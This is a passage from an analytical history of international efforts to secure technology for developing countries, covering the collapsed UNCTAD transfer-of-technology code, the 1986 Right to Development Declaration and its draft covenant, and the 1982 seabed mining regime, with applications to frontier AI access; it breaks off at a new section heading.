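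Group D proposed to condemn any practice that conflicted with the code's objectives. China proposed to condemn practices that were "unduly restrictive", taking into account circumstances in both countries, and the chairman of the working group built a compromise on that phrase. In its account of the talks, UNCTAD's secretariat thought the last text negotiated was the first to clearly identify the criteria for judging a practice. Under that text, a practice would be judged by whether it had adverse effects on the development of the buyer's country "and" on competition. If "and" has its ordinary meaning, harm to development alone would not have been enough to condemn a practice, and the G77 had made a large concession.

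Carlos Correa, an Argentine official and another of the six experts, favoured the developing countries' aims but accepted that the content of the development test was hard to define in general terms, because it depended on each country's idea of development. Competition law, by contrast, had decades of cases behind it. Joel Davidow, an American lawyer in the same group, objected to the phrase about adverse effects on the transfer itself. He argued that a buyer barred from exporting still gets the technology, and that the harm is to trade in the goods made with it.

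### A licence between strangers

Suppose a chemical company in a rich country licenses a process for making a dye to an independent firm in a developing country. The licence has three restrictive terms:

- The buyer may not export the dye.
- It must buy the catalyst from the seller, although other companies make a suitable one.
- It must give the seller exclusive rights to any improvement it makes to the process, in return for a small fee.

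The seller has patents in two neighbouring countries and has licensed nobody else. Its know-how is still secret. Several other companies offer rival processes.

The analysis has two steps: whether a term matches a practice on the list, and whether the chapeau condemns it in these circumstances.

The G77's version of the list covers the export ban and has no exceptions. Group B's version covers only "unreasonable" bans and exempts several kinds, including bans on exports to countries where the know-how is still confidential. That exemption would probably allow the whole ban. Under Group D's version, the seller could ban exports to the two neighbours where it has patents, but not elsewhere.

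Every bloc's list includes the duty to buy the catalyst. All the blocs would excuse a seller that needs this duty to protect the quality of goods sold under its own trade mark or to meet a performance guarantee, if it cannot adequately specify the ingredient or would have to reveal more technology to do so. Here the buyer sells under its own name and can get the catalyst elsewhere, so the seller has no such excuse. But Group B wanted to add the word "unduly", which would let the seller argue that it had not unduly restricted the buyer's sources.

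In the G77's version, a seller should not demand improvements on an exclusive basis "or" without giving something in return, so exclusivity alone puts the improvements clause on the list. The other blocs left out "or", so under their wording a clause has to be both exclusive and unpaid. The small fee therefore takes it off the list unless the seller is abusing a dominant position.

At the second step, all three terms would probably fail the test in the G77's chapeau, because the country loses export earnings, a local catalyst maker loses a customer, and a foreign company controls what local engineers invent. All three would probably pass the test in Group B's chapeau, because the rival processes keep the market competitive. If the seller had owned the only workable process, the catalyst and improvements clauses might have helped it keep its monopoly, and they could then have failed both tests.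 The 1987 experts noted that the two tests overlap a good deal. The tests differ most when, as here, the market is competitive but the individual buyer is weak.

### The same licence inside one company

Now suppose the chemical company owns the dye firm. Group B's long-standing text normally allows restrictions that divide work sensibly between a parent and its subsidiary, unless the corporate group is abusing a dominant position, for example by unreasonably restraining a competitor. The text would therefore let the parent require the dye firm to supply only its home market, use the group's own catalyst and pass its improvements to head office.

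Under the G77's 1985 text, whether a restriction in a technology transfer contract is allowed depends on the laws and development policies of the country where the factory is. A ban on exporting the factory's products is not allowed if the government has a policy of promoting manufactured exports. A clause on catalysts may be allowed if the country has no law or policy on them. Group D and China did not mention subsidiaries in their proposals for the chapeau (the introductory text), but UNCTAD's secretariat pointed out that the draft's definition of a party already included them.

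Group B had a reasonable argument based on competition law. A parent and its subsidiary do not normally compete, so there is little competition between them for a rule to protect. Davidow argued that condemning a company's instructions to a firm it owns amounts to regulating investment, and that the only standard for doing so is each country's national interest, which is too specific to that country to serve as a neutral rule.

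But exempting subsidiaries would have excluded many of the dealings the code was meant to regulate. Vaitsos had found the worst overpricing in Colombia in foreign-owned subsidiaries. SUNS (1989), a news service covering trade and development, later reported that much of the technology flow UNCTAD measured through machinery sales, foreign investment and royalties was between parents and subsidiaries, and added little to local capacity. An exemption would also have given sellers a reason to set up a subsidiary instead of licensing a local firm. Baptista said that Western governments treated a subsidiary as either a local company or part of its parent, depending on which suited them. He asked whether they would give up their right to protect such companies abroad.

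The conference ended without agreement on how the code should treat subsidiaries. The chairman of the working group had wanted to leave them out of the text, because any wording would favour one side. According to *United Nations* (Raghavan, 1985), a report from Geneva, the delegates worked through Thursday night and reached a tentative formula. The listed practices would not be "inappropriate" between related companies, provided they complied with the national laws and declared development policies of the buyer's country. Group B rejected the formula, and the talks stopped at 4 a.m. on Saturday 1 June. G77 sources named the Netherlands, the United Kingdom and the United States as the hard-liners.

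The rejected condition was modest. It would have added only a requirement that subsidiaries comply with the host country's declared development policies. Subsidiaries must already obey the host country's laws, and chapter 2, which all the blocs had accepted, asks suppliers to respect those laws and have "proper regard" for the policies. But a government can announce a policy much more easily than it can pass a law, so a company could not know in advance what it would have to comply with.

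### Ten years of consultations

The General Assembly asked UNCTAD to keep consulting governments. Five of the six experts met in Geneva in August 1987, and Soltysinski contributed a paper. They recommended a competition test and accepted that it would make chapter 4 inapplicable to companies under common control. National laws could still use a development test and regulate subsidiaries. The recommendation would have given Group B most of what it had asked for, and three of the five experts at the meeting came from developing countries. However, the experts were advising in a personal capacity, and no agreement followed.

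Correa urged the developing countries to accept the deal. He thought they had no chance of getting the development test approved, and that the agreed chapters were worth having. He also warned that if the talks lapsed, the subject would move to the trade negotiations, where the terms would be worse.

In 1992 UNCTAD's members recognised that the conditions for full agreement did not exist, and the General Assembly repeated this in 1993. In *Negotiations on an International Code of Conduct on the Transfer of Technology* (1995), UNCTAD's Secretary-General advised governments either to suspend the negotiations formally or to close them and publish the results. By then TRIPS, the World Trade Organization's agreement on intellectual property, had adopted the competition test.

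### Why it failed

Raghavan's report treats the subsidiary dispute as decisive, and a settlement there would have made the other disputes easier to resolve. The secretariat's account also places the difficulty there. But the dispute explains the timing of the breakdown better than it explains the ten years that followed. The law chapter was still formally empty, the wording of the competition criterion and of several practices was unfinished, and the experts' later proposal to take subsidiaries out of chapter 4 did not revive the talks.

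Correa put more weight on lost bargaining power. In the 1970s, high oil prices and the economic success of several developing countries had given the developing world a basis for demanding a new order. By 1987 most developing countries had heavy foreign debts and slow growth, and Correa thought it "completely unrealistic" to expect concessions from the developed world. In a September 1984 address printed in UNCTAD (1985), UNCTAD's Secretary-General, Gamani Corea, had similarly spoken of recession, payments problems and a dangerous weakening of multilateral cooperation. The debt crisis also changed what developing countries wanted. Governments that had screened foreign investors were now trying to attract them, and even the Andean countries revised Decision 24.

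The dates do not fit this explanation perfectly. The debt crisis began only in 1982, but the 1987 experts found that progress had slowed considerably from 1980. Debt can explain why the G77 never recovered its position, but not the initial slowdown.

Western governments' defence of their own companies fits the early slowdown better. These governments had agreed to discuss codes as part of an exchange in which companies promised good behaviour and developing countries promised freedom of contract, open markets and equal treatment of foreign firms. The G77's drafts offered little of that, since they left every country free to keep stricter laws. American licensing specialists had access to their government's preparations. One of them, Blair, spent a full day at the State Department in January 1981 going through chapter 5. He thought the code would discourage technology transfer and that developing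 countries would do better with strong patents and strict trade-secret protection.

The code's universal scope strengthened Western resistance. The developing countries had conceived it for dealings between rich and poor countries, but it was to apply to everyone. A development test would therefore have applied to a licence between a German firm and an American one, although neither country's law had any such concept. Correa saw no reason for developed countries to accept it on those terms. Group B was not fully united, however. Baptista thought the European courts' concept of abuse of a dominant position was closer to the developing countries' approach than American law was.

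Some people doubted that governments could make technology transfer happen. An UNCTAD working group, whose findings the 1995 report summarises, concluded that government efforts had not necessarily produced more investment or technology from firms. It also found that a country does not acquire technological capability instantly, cheaply or automatically, even when the technology is widely available elsewhere, because the country needs skilled people, technical services, suppliers and stable policies. These findings imply limits to what the code could have achieved, but they are a poor explanation of its failure because the draft did not require anyone to transfer technology. Under chapter 5, either side may end negotiations if it decides that they cannot reach a satisfactory agreement.

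The defence of home companies best explains why the talks broke down in 1985, while the developing countries' weakness and change of policy best explain why they did not resume. One participant told Raghavan that multinational companies might ask for a code themselves once conflicting national laws began to trouble them. That pressure did not build, because many of those laws became more lenient.

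### What remained of it

Soltysinski noted in 1987 that some states had copied agreed provisions of the draft into their own regulations. Companies also reported using it as a reference when they negotiated contracts. This influence is hard to measure, partly because the draft also borrowed from national laws. According to Davidow, most of the practices in the early G77 drafts came from Mexican and Brazilian regulations, which American and European competition law had influenced. A country with a similar list in its law might have taken it from any of these sources.

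If the draft had passed, it would mainly have secured a weak form of the claim to receive. Buyers that had already found a willing seller could have expected fairer terms, fuller information and fewer restrictions, but those that could not find one would have gained only the general help requested of governments in chapter 6. The preamble recognises the right of all peoples to benefit from science and technology, but no chapter sets aside a share for them. UNCTAD members would have had a forum to discuss how the code was working, but no vote on what anyone did with a technology.

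The draft would have protected the freedom to build from restrictions imposed by sellers, but not from those imposed by governments. It would have discouraged companies from forbidding their licensees to do research or adapt a process to local conditions. It would not have covered a ban on exporting AI chips, because chapter 1 excludes the mere sale of goods. It might have covered a licence for the design of an AI model, but a government that blocked such a licence could have cited chapter 2, which says that states regulating transfers should recognise one another's sovereignty, including "the requirements of foreign policy and national security".

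## The 1986 Declaration on the Right to Development and its legal standing

Developing countries also pressed their claims through the UN's human rights bodies. In December 1986, eighteen months after the talks on the technology code broke down, the General Assembly declared development a human right. This appealed to governments that had just lost a long negotiation, because they would not have to offer anything in return for something they had a right to.

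### From a lecture to a declaration

Doudou Thiam, Senegal's foreign minister, spoke for a right to development in the General Assembly in September 1966. Most accounts of the right start with another Senegalese, the jurist Kéba M'Baye, who argued in a Strasbourg lecture, published in 1972, that development was a human right. Many people regard the right as a distinctively African contribution to human rights law, according to *The prospect of an international binding treaty on the right to development* (Tadeg, 2025).

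The UN Commission on Human Rights, the predecessor of the Human Rights Council, took up the idea in 1977. It asked for a study of the right's international dimensions that would take account of the New International Economic Order, according to Subedi's *Declaration on the Right to Development*, a legal history written for the UN. In 1979 the Commission reaffirmed that the right to development was a human right and added that equality of opportunity for development was "as much a prerogative of nations as of individuals within nations".

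The Commission had still not settled what the right contained, and in 1981 it gave that question to a working group of fifteen governmental experts. According to *Developing Rights* (1988), a law article on the Declaration, three each came from Africa (Algeria, Ethiopia and Senegal), Asia (India, Iraq and Syria), Latin America and the Caribbean (Cuba, Panama and Peru), the West (France, the Netherlands and the United States) and socialist Europe (Poland, the Soviet Union and Yugoslavia). The experts agreed fairly early to write a declaration, but not on what to put in it. By the end of their ninth session, in December 1984, they were still debating paragraphs of the preamble and had got no further than article 4. They sent a report with the rival drafts attached to the Commission, which passed everything on to the General Assembly.

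The Assembly's Third Committee, which handles human rights, finished the text in 1986. Some delegations thought it belonged in the Second Committee, which handles economic questions.

### The vote and the objections

On 4 December 1986 the General Assembly adopted the Declaration by 146 votes to 1. The United States voted against it. Denmark, Finland, West Germany, Iceland, Israel, Japan, Sweden and the United Kingdom abstained.

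This was a better result than the Charter of Economic Rights and Duties of States got in 1974. Of the sixteen states that had opposed the Charter or abstained on it, ten neither opposed the Declaration nor abstained, including France, Canada, Italy and the Netherlands. Their main complaint about the Charter had been its clause on compensation for nationalised property, and the Declaration had no such clause. But Finland, Iceland and Sweden abstained on the Declaration, though they had neither opposed the Charter nor abstained on it.

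The Nordic countries explained their doubts through Norway, which did not itself abstain. They disliked phrases such as "the human rights of peoples" and regretted "the continual emphasis on the right of States rather than individuals". They also rejected any suggestion that people must wait for a certain level of development, or for a new economic order, before enjoying their individual rights. Earlier in the debate, according to *Developing Rights*, India's delegate had called human rights an abstraction for the poor. He considered food without liberty and liberty without food equally degrading, and thought that building the new order mattered more than deciding which came first. Ireland took a middle position, seeing the right as a useful way to connect existing rights but not as a new primary right.

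The American objection predated the Declaration. In the working group, Peter Berger had warned that a right of collectivities would in practice be a right of states. The United States held to this view after the vote. Subedi reports that it recorded its opposition in a separate statement at the 1992 Rio conference on environment and development, where governments adopted a declaration that included the right to development.

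### Who holds the right and who owes the duties

Article 1 of the UN General Assembly's *Declaration on the Right to Development* (1986) entitles "every human person and all peoples" to take part in, contribute to and enjoy development. Article 2 makes the human person the central subject of development. Neither article explicitly gives states the right to development.

States have a less direct claim to the right. Article 2(3) gives them "the right and the duty" to make national development policies, and the preamble calls equality of opportunity a prerogative "both of nations and of individuals who make up nations". Subedi thinks these passages can support a claim by one state against another, although individuals remain the main holders. Article 2(3) also requires the policies to aim to improve the well-being of the whole population, with people's "active, free and meaningful participation"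 and a fair distribution of the benefits. A government that relied on it to defend a national AI programme would have to show that the programme met these conditions, which a surveillance system probably would not.

The Declaration places most duties on states, but its wording varies on which states. The preamble gives "their States", meaning each population's own government, the primary responsibility for creating favourable conditions for peoples and individuals. Article 3(1) makes states responsible for "national and international conditions". Article 3(3) gives them a duty to cooperate in ensuring development and removing obstacles to it, and article 4(1) gives them a duty to take steps to formulate international development policies. On paper, these duties are firmer than the "should" that governs technology transfer in the 1974 Charter. However, a breach would be hard to prove if a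 state held talks and drafted a policy but gave very little.

A UN task force later distinguished three levels of state responsibility: states acting together in global and regional partnerships, states acting alone when they adopt policies that affect people outside their jurisdiction, and states making development policy at home. An export ban on advanced chips would come under the second level. The exporting state would then be answerable for the ban's effects abroad, but this would not determine whether the ban was wrong.

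Article 1(2) ties the right to development to self-determination, the right of peoples to decide their own political status and pursue their own development. Self-determination includes full sovereignty over their "natural wealth and resources". The 1974 Declaration had extended sovereignty to all economic activities, so the 1986 text is narrower and may offer less support to a state that wants to build its own technology.

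The Declaration retains the new international economic order as an aim. Under article 3(3), states "should" exercise their rights and fulfil their duties in a way that promotes such an order. According to the preamble, efforts to protect human rights should go together with efforts to establish it. Neither passage incorporates the Programme of Action or its list of measures on technology.

### What a claim to technology must rest on

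The Declaration does not mention technology. Nor do the words "science", "know-how" and "transfer" appear anywhere in its preamble or its ten articles. Anyone who uses it to claim a technology has to infer the claim, and the nearest wording is in article 4(2), on help for developing countries. The inference needs four steps:

1. States have a duty to cooperate in ensuring development.
2. International cooperation is essential in providing developing countries with "appropriate means and facilities".
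3. The technology in question is one of those means.
4. A state that has it must therefore provide it, or get its companies to do so.

The first two steps come from articles 3(3) and 4(2). The third is a question of fact. It is easier to answer for a vaccine or a power grid than for frontier AI, because a country may be able to meet the same need with an older or openly available model. The fourth step does not appear in the Declaration. A rich state can cooperate through loans, trade or training and still keep a particular technology to itself. Article 4(2) also describes cooperation as a complement to developing countries' own efforts.

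The International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights, which the Declaration's preamble recalls, is a more direct basis for claims to frontier AI. Article 15 recognises everyone's right to enjoy the benefits of scientific progress and its applications. The Covenant is binding, but the right belongs to individuals, and the United States has never ratified the Covenant.

The Declaration gives little more support to the other three claims to technology. A state claiming the freedom to build can cite its right to make development policy and the Declaration's condemnation of foreign interference. A state claiming a vote can cite the entitlement to take part in development, though the most detailed wording on participation concerns a population's part in its own government's policies. On the claim to a share, article 2(3) likewise looks inward, calling for a fair distribution of benefits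 within a country, not among countries. The clearest promise of money from abroad is in article 7, which repeats the 1974 Charter's call to disarm and spend the savings on development.

### Is it a right at all?

Jack Donnelly, an American political scientist, published the best-known attack on the idea of a right to development, "In Search of the Unicorn", in 1985. He examined the legal sources that supporters relied on, including the UN Charter and the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, and did not find the right in them. He also argued that even if it is right that everyone should prosper, it does not follow that anyone has a right to prosperity that someone else has a duty to supply.

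Part of the dispute is about who can hold such a right. Donnelly thought that human rights belong to human beings, so a state's claim to development, whatever its merits, is not a human right. The Dutch writer K. de Vey Mestdagh had reached a similar conclusion in 1981 and proposed speaking simply of a right of individuals and states to development. The United States was still making this argument in 2024, when its delegate told the Third Committee that "states do not have human rights, they guarantee them to individual human beings", according to Global Policy UN Watch's *UNGA Third Committee adopts resolution on Right to Development* (2024).

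Mihir Kanade, who chaired the group that drafted a treaty on the right, had told the same committee the month before that collective rights are already law. The first article of both main human rights covenants says that all peoples have the right to self-determination and may freely pursue their development. This is a good answer to the claim that peoples cannot have rights, but it does not help a government much, because the covenants give the right to peoples rather than states.

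It is harder to say who would have violated the right. Global Issues' *The right to development* (2026), a UN News explainer, compares a child born in a country with working schools and fair elections with one born in a country devastated by poverty, conflict or corruption, and reports that the UN considers the gap between them a violation of the right to development. Someone is normally responsible for a violation, but for the second child that might be a corrupt government at home, a foreign lender, the states that wrote the trade rules, or nobody in particular.

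Arjun Sengupta, an Indian economist whom the UN appointed as its Independent Expert on the right to development in 1998, tried to supply the missing content. He treated it as a right to a process. On his account, the right advances when people's enjoyment of at least one human right, such as food, schooling or free speech, improves and their enjoyment of none declines. Economic growth matters because it pays for improvements in the other rights. He proposed that other states meet their duties through development compacts, in which a poor country commits to a programme that respects rights and donors commit to covering the costs it cannot meet.

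This is much more definite than the Declaration. The no-fall condition may be too strict, since few real budgets protect every right at least as well as before. But much of Donnelly's argument about duties still applies to the compacts, because a donor owes what it has promised in a compact but the theory does not require it to sign one.

Other defenders place the duty on states collectively. Tadeg draws on Margot Salomon and Olivier De Schutter, who argue that states shape the world economy together and so share responsibility for its effects on the poor. On this view, the right does not need to identify a single duty-bearer. I see no problem with this as an argument for changing trade rules, which states can only do together.

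A duty that everyone shares is less useful to a government that needs one machine from one country, because it does not require that particular country to sell.

Mohammed Bedjaoui, the Algerian jurist who had defended the Charter, made the strongest claims for the right to development. He saw it as the core right from which other human rights come, and its international side as a right to a fair share of the world's economic and social well-being. He also placed it in *jus cogens*, the small group of rules that no treaty may override. If he were correct, a state could challenge a treaty that took away its means of development even after signing it. Few lawyers have agreed that the right has this status. The International Law Commission's 2022 illustrative list of *jus cogens* rules included self-determination but not the right to development.

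Some critics think that the right adds nothing. De Vey Mestdagh described its individual side as an aggregate of other human rights, and anyone who already has rights to food, education and free speech gains little from a further right to all of them. Tadeg replies that the right adds an international dimension, because most human rights treaties concern what a government owes its own people. That is a fair answer, but it relies entirely on the part of the right that the Declaration defines least, and Tadeg accepts that the right's international obligations are generic.

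The Nordic concern was that governments would use the right to excuse denying other rights. Critics from developing countries shared it, including the Kenyan lawyer Yash Ghai, whose 1989 study was titled *Whose Human Right to Development?* The Declaration offers little support for such an excuse. Its preamble says that promoting some rights "cannot justify the denial of other human rights", and article 6(3) treats the failure to observe civil and political rights as a cause of obstacles to development. Sengupta's test also rules out censorship as a means to growth.

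Governments do not always speak that way. Xinhua's *China calls for stronger global cooperation to advance right to development* (2026) quotes a Chinese diplomat, Sun Lei, as saying that without development "there would be no human rights to speak of", although he also said all types of rights deserve equal importance. In the 2024 debate, Egypt objected to human rights conditions that impede developing countries' access to finance. That position is defensible because such conditions may hurt the people they are meant to protect, but it also suits a government with a poor human rights record.

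### Vienna and the African Charter

The Declaration is not a treaty and does not have a treaty's binding force. Its political standing improved in 1993, when the World Conference on Human Rights in Vienna, with the United States taking part, reaffirmed by consensus that the right to development is universal and inalienable. The conference's final document added that a lack of development does not justify curtailing other human rights. Later UN texts, including the Millennium Declaration of 2000 and the Sustainable Development Goals, also drew on the idea of a right to development.

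This is better evidence of general acceptance than the 1974 Charter had, but it does not establish a customary duty to transfer technology. States accepted a broad right that does not mention technology, and they do not generally transfer it out of a sense of legal obligation. The United States could also argue that it has objected from the start, although its agreement at Vienna would weaken that argument.

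The right to development is binding in Africa under Article 22 of the African Charter on Human and Peoples' Rights, a treaty that African states adopted in 1981. The article gives all peoples a right to economic, social and cultural development and requires states, individually or collectively, to ensure that peoples can exercise it.

The leading case concerns the Endorois, a herding people who lived around Lake Bogoria in Kenya's Rift Valley. In the 1970s the Kenyan government removed them to create a game reserve. They lost grazing land, medicinal salt licks and religious sites, and received little compensation. Two organisations complained on their behalf to the African Commission on Human and Peoples' Rights, which supervises the African Charter.

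In November 2009 the Commission found that Kenya had violated article 22, along with the community's rights to property, culture, religion and natural resources. It reasoned that people must be able to take part in decisions about development and that the result must improve their lives. A state that fails to meet either requirement violates the right to development. Kenya had not obtained the Endorois' consent to the reserve or given them an adequate share of its benefits. The Commission recommended that Kenya recognise their ownership, return the land, and pay compensation and royalties.

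The Endorois decision shows that a court-like body can apply the right to particular facts, which partly answers Donnelly's complaint about vagueness. But that case was a people's claim against its own government. The Commission had applied article 22 between states in an earlier case, which the Democratic Republic of the Congo brought against Burundi, Rwanda and Uganda. It found that the three had violated the Congolese people's right to development by exploiting natural resources in territory their forces occupied. Their duty was to stop taking what belonged to others, and neither decision required a state to supply something the claimant had never had.

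The Commission also depends on governments to carry out its recommendations, and Kenya was slow to act on them. Article 22 binds only the African states that are parties to the treaty, while most companies that build frontier AI are in the United States and China.

### The draft covenant

The Human Rights Council began work on a worldwide treaty on the right to development in 2018, and its working group produced drafts in January 2020, November 2022 and July 2023. The group called the last draft a "covenant" instead of a "convention" to put it on a par with the two main human rights covenants. The Council then sent it to the General Assembly.

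The draft has 39 articles, and article 13 covers technology. According to Tadeg, states would have a duty to cooperate on technology transfer, science and innovation, and to spread environmentally friendly technologies. They would also share more knowledge "on mutually agreed terms". This wording protects suppliers, much as the 1974 Charter and the UNCTAD code did, because they can refuse the terms or ask a high price. Tadeg, who supports the covenant, regrets that it does not specify how states would meet these commitments.

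Article 14 relates more closely to the freedom to build. It forbids states to use economic or political measures to force another state to subordinate its sovereignty, in nearly the same words as article 32 of the 1974 Charter. An embargo meant to make a government close its AI laboratories might fall under it. An export ban that only withholds the best chips is a harder case, because the exporter is not demanding that the other state do anything.

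Enforcement would be light, with a conference of the member states overseeing the covenant through voluntary reporting. Later protocols would add detail, and Tadeg would like one of them to cover intellectual property and access to technology. Each protocol would have to be negotiated separately, and the states that hold the technology could choose not to join.

Zamir Akram, the Pakistani diplomat who chaired the working group, said in 2024 that a group of countries from the Global North had dissociated themselves from the negotiations for a treaty on the right to development, leaving mainly countries from the Global South to negotiate the text. Kanade attributed this to politics and described opponents as "quarreling with the law that is already accepted". But the absent governments also had a practical reason to stay out, because a treaty would turn broad phrases they had tolerated for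 decades into obligations.

### Recent votes and the fortieth anniversary

Voting on the right to development has become more divided. In 2005, the Third Committee backed that year's draft resolution by 172 to 2, with 5 abstentions, according to *Voting Record on the Draft Resolution on the Right to Development* (2005) from Human Rights Voices, a campaign site critical of the UN. The United States and the Marshall Islands voted against. On 13 November 2024, the committee adopted that year's resolution by 129 to 25, with 30 abstentions, according to TWN, an advocacy network for developing countries. Counting abstentions, support had fallen from 96 to 70 percent.

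The covenant probably explains much of the change. Hungary, speaking for the European Union, said that many questions about its substance and form were still open. New Zealand and Switzerland supported the goal of realising the right but did not think a binding treaty was a suitable way to pursue it. Chile abstained because it saw neither broad agreement on the need for a treaty nor clarity about the right's content. The United States objected more fundamentally, arguing that the resolution put development above human rights and that the right had no agreed international meaning.

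Pakistan had wanted the General Assembly to adopt the covenant during the session that ended in September 2025, but this did not happen. GCHRAGD's *Expert Mechanism on the Right to Development* (2025) records that the covenant was in intergovernmental negotiations in New York. The expert mechanism, a UN advisory body on the right, has since extended its work to AI. In September 2025, a draft resolution from the Non-Aligned Movement (UN Human Rights Council, 2025) recalled the movement's support for the covenant.

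The treaty was still unfinished when governments met on 23 September 2026 to mark the Declaration's fortieth anniversary, which fell on 4 December. *UN calls for renewed efforts to realize right to development* (Zhang, 2026) reports that China called for work on a convention to advance, and that Burundi, speaking for the African Group, asked for the "meaningful operationalization" of the right. The UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, warned that AI could improve lives but also drive exclusion. allAfrica's *Right to Development* (2026) reports that he pointed to the Sustainable Development Goals, which are not binding, as the way to realize the right.

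The United States had already opposed a claim to technology in July 2026, when it and Israel cast the only votes against a UN declaration on urban development. The declaration passed with 148 votes in favour. Xinhua's *U.S., Israel vote against almost universally accepted UN resolution* (2026) reports that the American delegate rejected, among other things, its wording on technology transfers to developing countries.

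Supporters of the right now connect it to technology, which the Declaration did not do. *40年后，当“发展”被“安全”边缘化* (Huang 2026), a commentary from the Shanghai Academy of Social Sciences, argues that developing countries face a "new dependence" in technology, data and standards, a phrase that recalls the dependency theory behind the 1974 programme. At an anniversary event on 30 October, Sun Lei called for faster technology transfer and knowledge sharing to close the AI divide. Neither Xinhua's account of the speech nor the 1974 Declaration's principle on access to technology identifies who must provide the technology.

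## Seabed mining and nuclear fuel: two earlier tests of pooling

Developing countries have also twice had to decide whether an entire advanced industry should belong to one international body. Most of them wanted this for deep seabed mining, and in 1969 many voted to stop everyone from mining until such a body existed. But many have resisted it for uranium enrichment, which makes reactor fuel and can also make bomb material, even when they were offered a guaranteed supply of fuel.

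### Pardo and the common heritage

In 1967 Malta, which had been independent for three years, asked the General Assembly to discuss who should control the seabed beyond national waters. Its ambassador, Arvid Pardo, opened the debate with a speech on 1 November. Much of the first part, recorded in the UN General Assembly's *First Committee, 1515th Meeting* (1967), concerns manganese nodules, potato-shaped lumps of ore that lie on the ocean floor at depths of 1,500 to 6,000 metres. Pardo took his figures from a book by John Mero, who estimated that the nodules in the Pacific held enough copper for 6,000 years at the 1960 rate of use, compared with 40 years for known reserves on land. Mero thought a company could mine, ship and process a ton of nodules for about $28.50 and get metal worth $40 to $100.

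Pardo argued that existing law encouraged those with the technology to take the seabed for themselves. He predicted a scramble larger than the colonial one in Africa and Asia, with an arms race on the ocean floor. "The strong would get stronger, the rich richer," he said. He also expected cheap metal from the nodules to hold down prices, which would hurt countries that exported the same minerals from mines on land. A member of the US Congress had asked why Malta was in a hurry when nobody could yet mine the deep seabed. Pardo replied that governments should think about international control while they still had a choice.

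That afternoon Pardo called for a treaty and an agency that would hold the seabed as trustee for all countries. He estimated that within a few years the agency could have about $5 billion a year to spend on poor countries. The idea became known as the common heritage of mankind, a phrase that appears in a resolution he read out, which a conference of lawyers had passed that July. Under this principle, an area belongs to no state, and states manage it together and share its benefits, so each has a claim to a vote and a share. In return, every state gives up the freedom to take whatever it can reach.

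### The moratorium of 1969

Two years later eleven developing countries, among them Brazil, Chile, Kuwait and Mexico, proposed a ban on exploiting the deep seabed until an international regime existed. The resolution that the UN General Assembly (1969) adopted states that, until then, states and persons "are bound to refrain from all activities of exploitation" in the area and no claim to any part of it is valid. The resolution is worded as an order but was only a recommendation.

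The ban passed in committee by 52 votes to 27, with 35 abstentions, according to the UN General Assembly's *Report of the First Committee* (1969), which lists each country's vote. The United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France, Japan, Canada, Australia and most of Europe voted against it. Finland and Sweden were the only Western industrial countries in favour. The General Assembly's *Question of the reservation exclusively for peaceful purposes of the sea-bed* (1969) records the final vote on 15 December as 62 to 28, with 28 abstentions.

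Developing countries were less united than those totals suggest. Indonesia, the Philippines, Senegal, Cameroon and Egypt (then the United Arab Republic) abstained in committee, and Liberia and Malta voted against the ban. Malta's own draft resolution asked for a conference to define where national jurisdiction ended, since the 1958 treaty on the continental shelf had left the limit vague. Banning exploitation beyond an undefined limit gave coastal states a reason to claim more seabed. American diplomats made this objection too, and added that a ban would slow the development of mining technology. Chile, Ecuador and Peru, which sponsored the ban, had little to lose near home because they already claimed the sea and seabed out to 200 miles.

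On the same day the committee voted 99 to 1 for a study of an international body with power to "regulate, co-ordinate, supervise and control" seabed mining. The United States, Britain, France and Japan voted in favour, and Mongolia, the one opponent, later said it had voted no by mistake. According to UN General Assembly records, Denmark had told the committee a month earlier that it regarded the seabed as the common heritage of mankind, yet it voted against the moratorium. The industrial countries were willing to discuss a common regime but not to accept a moratorium first.

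The principle itself met little resistance. The UN General Assembly's *Declaration of Principles Governing the Sea-Bed and the Ocean Floor* (1970) passed by 108 votes to none, with 14 abstentions. Four years later the developing countries put it into article 29 of the Assembly's *Charter of Economic Rights and Duties of States*. Article 29 says that all states "shall ensure" that everyone shares equitably in the benefits of the seabed, with particular regard to developing countries, whereas article 13, on technology transfer, uses only "should". Article 29 also leaves the regime to a treaty "of a universal character, generally agreed upon", so its drafters accepted that a majority could not set up the regime alone.

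The moratorium is the clearest case of developing countries asking everyone to stop an advanced activity until one body could run it. But it covered only exploitation, so companies could still look for nodules and develop the technology by designing and testing dredges.

### How the 1982 Convention was meant to work

The UN conference that wrote the treaty opened in 1973 and took nine years. The G77 at first wanted the new body to control all the mining, either directly or through contractors, which would have been full pooling. The industrial countries wanted an office that issued licences. In 1976 the American secretary of state, Henry Kissinger, backed a compromise in which private companies and an international enterprise would both mine, and offered to help the enterprise with money and technology.

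The 1982 Convention on the Law of the Sea adopted this parallel system. It created the International Seabed Authority, to which every party to the Convention belongs. The Authority has an Assembly in which each member has one vote, a Council of 36 members that approves contracts, and its own mining company, the Enterprise. Annex III to the Convention, which the United Nations publishes with the main text, lays down what a private company had to do to get a mine site:

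1. The company finds a member state to sponsor it, and pays $500,000 to apply.
2. It surveys an area large enough for two mines, divides it into two parts of equal estimated value, and gives the Authority its data on both.
3. Within 45 days the Authority chooses one part and reserves it for the Enterprise or for developing countries. The company gets the other.
4. The company promises to make its mining technology available to the Enterprise on request.
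5. When production starts, the company pays the Authority part of what it earns.
6. The Enterprise decides whether to mine the reserved site, alone or with a partner. If it declines, a developing country may apply.

Steps 2 and 3 work like one child cutting a cake and another choosing a slice. The company does not know which part it will keep, so it has a reason to divide the area fairly. It also pays for prospecting on both parts, so the Enterprise gets a surveyed site without paying to find one.

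A company could pay a charge on the value of its metal, set at 5 percent for the first ten years and 12 percent after that. If its metal was worth $300 million a year, it would owe $15 million a year at first and $36 million a year later. Alternatively, it could pay a lower charge plus a share of its net proceeds from mining that rose with its profits, from 35 percent to as much as 70 percent. The rules also limited how much of the seabed the companies of any one country could hold, to prevent a monopoly.

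Article 5 of the annex covers the company's promise to make its technology available to the Enterprise. The Enterprise could invoke the promise only if it could not buy equally good technology on the open market, and it had to buy on "fair and reasonable commercial terms". The company could use a machine that someone else owned and that was not generally for sale only if the owner assured it in writing that the Enterprise could have the machine too. Developing countries could invoke the same promise for a reserved site, unless the Enterprise had already asked for the company's technology. If the two sides disagreed about the price, either could go to binding arbitration. A company that broke its promise risked a fine or the loss of its contract.

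This was the strongest form of the claim to receive. Under the draft UNCTAD code a seller could leave any negotiation, but a seabed miner could leave only by giving up its mine. The Convention still did not make technology free, and the duty to provide it would have ended ten years after the Enterprise began commercial production.

### The American refusal

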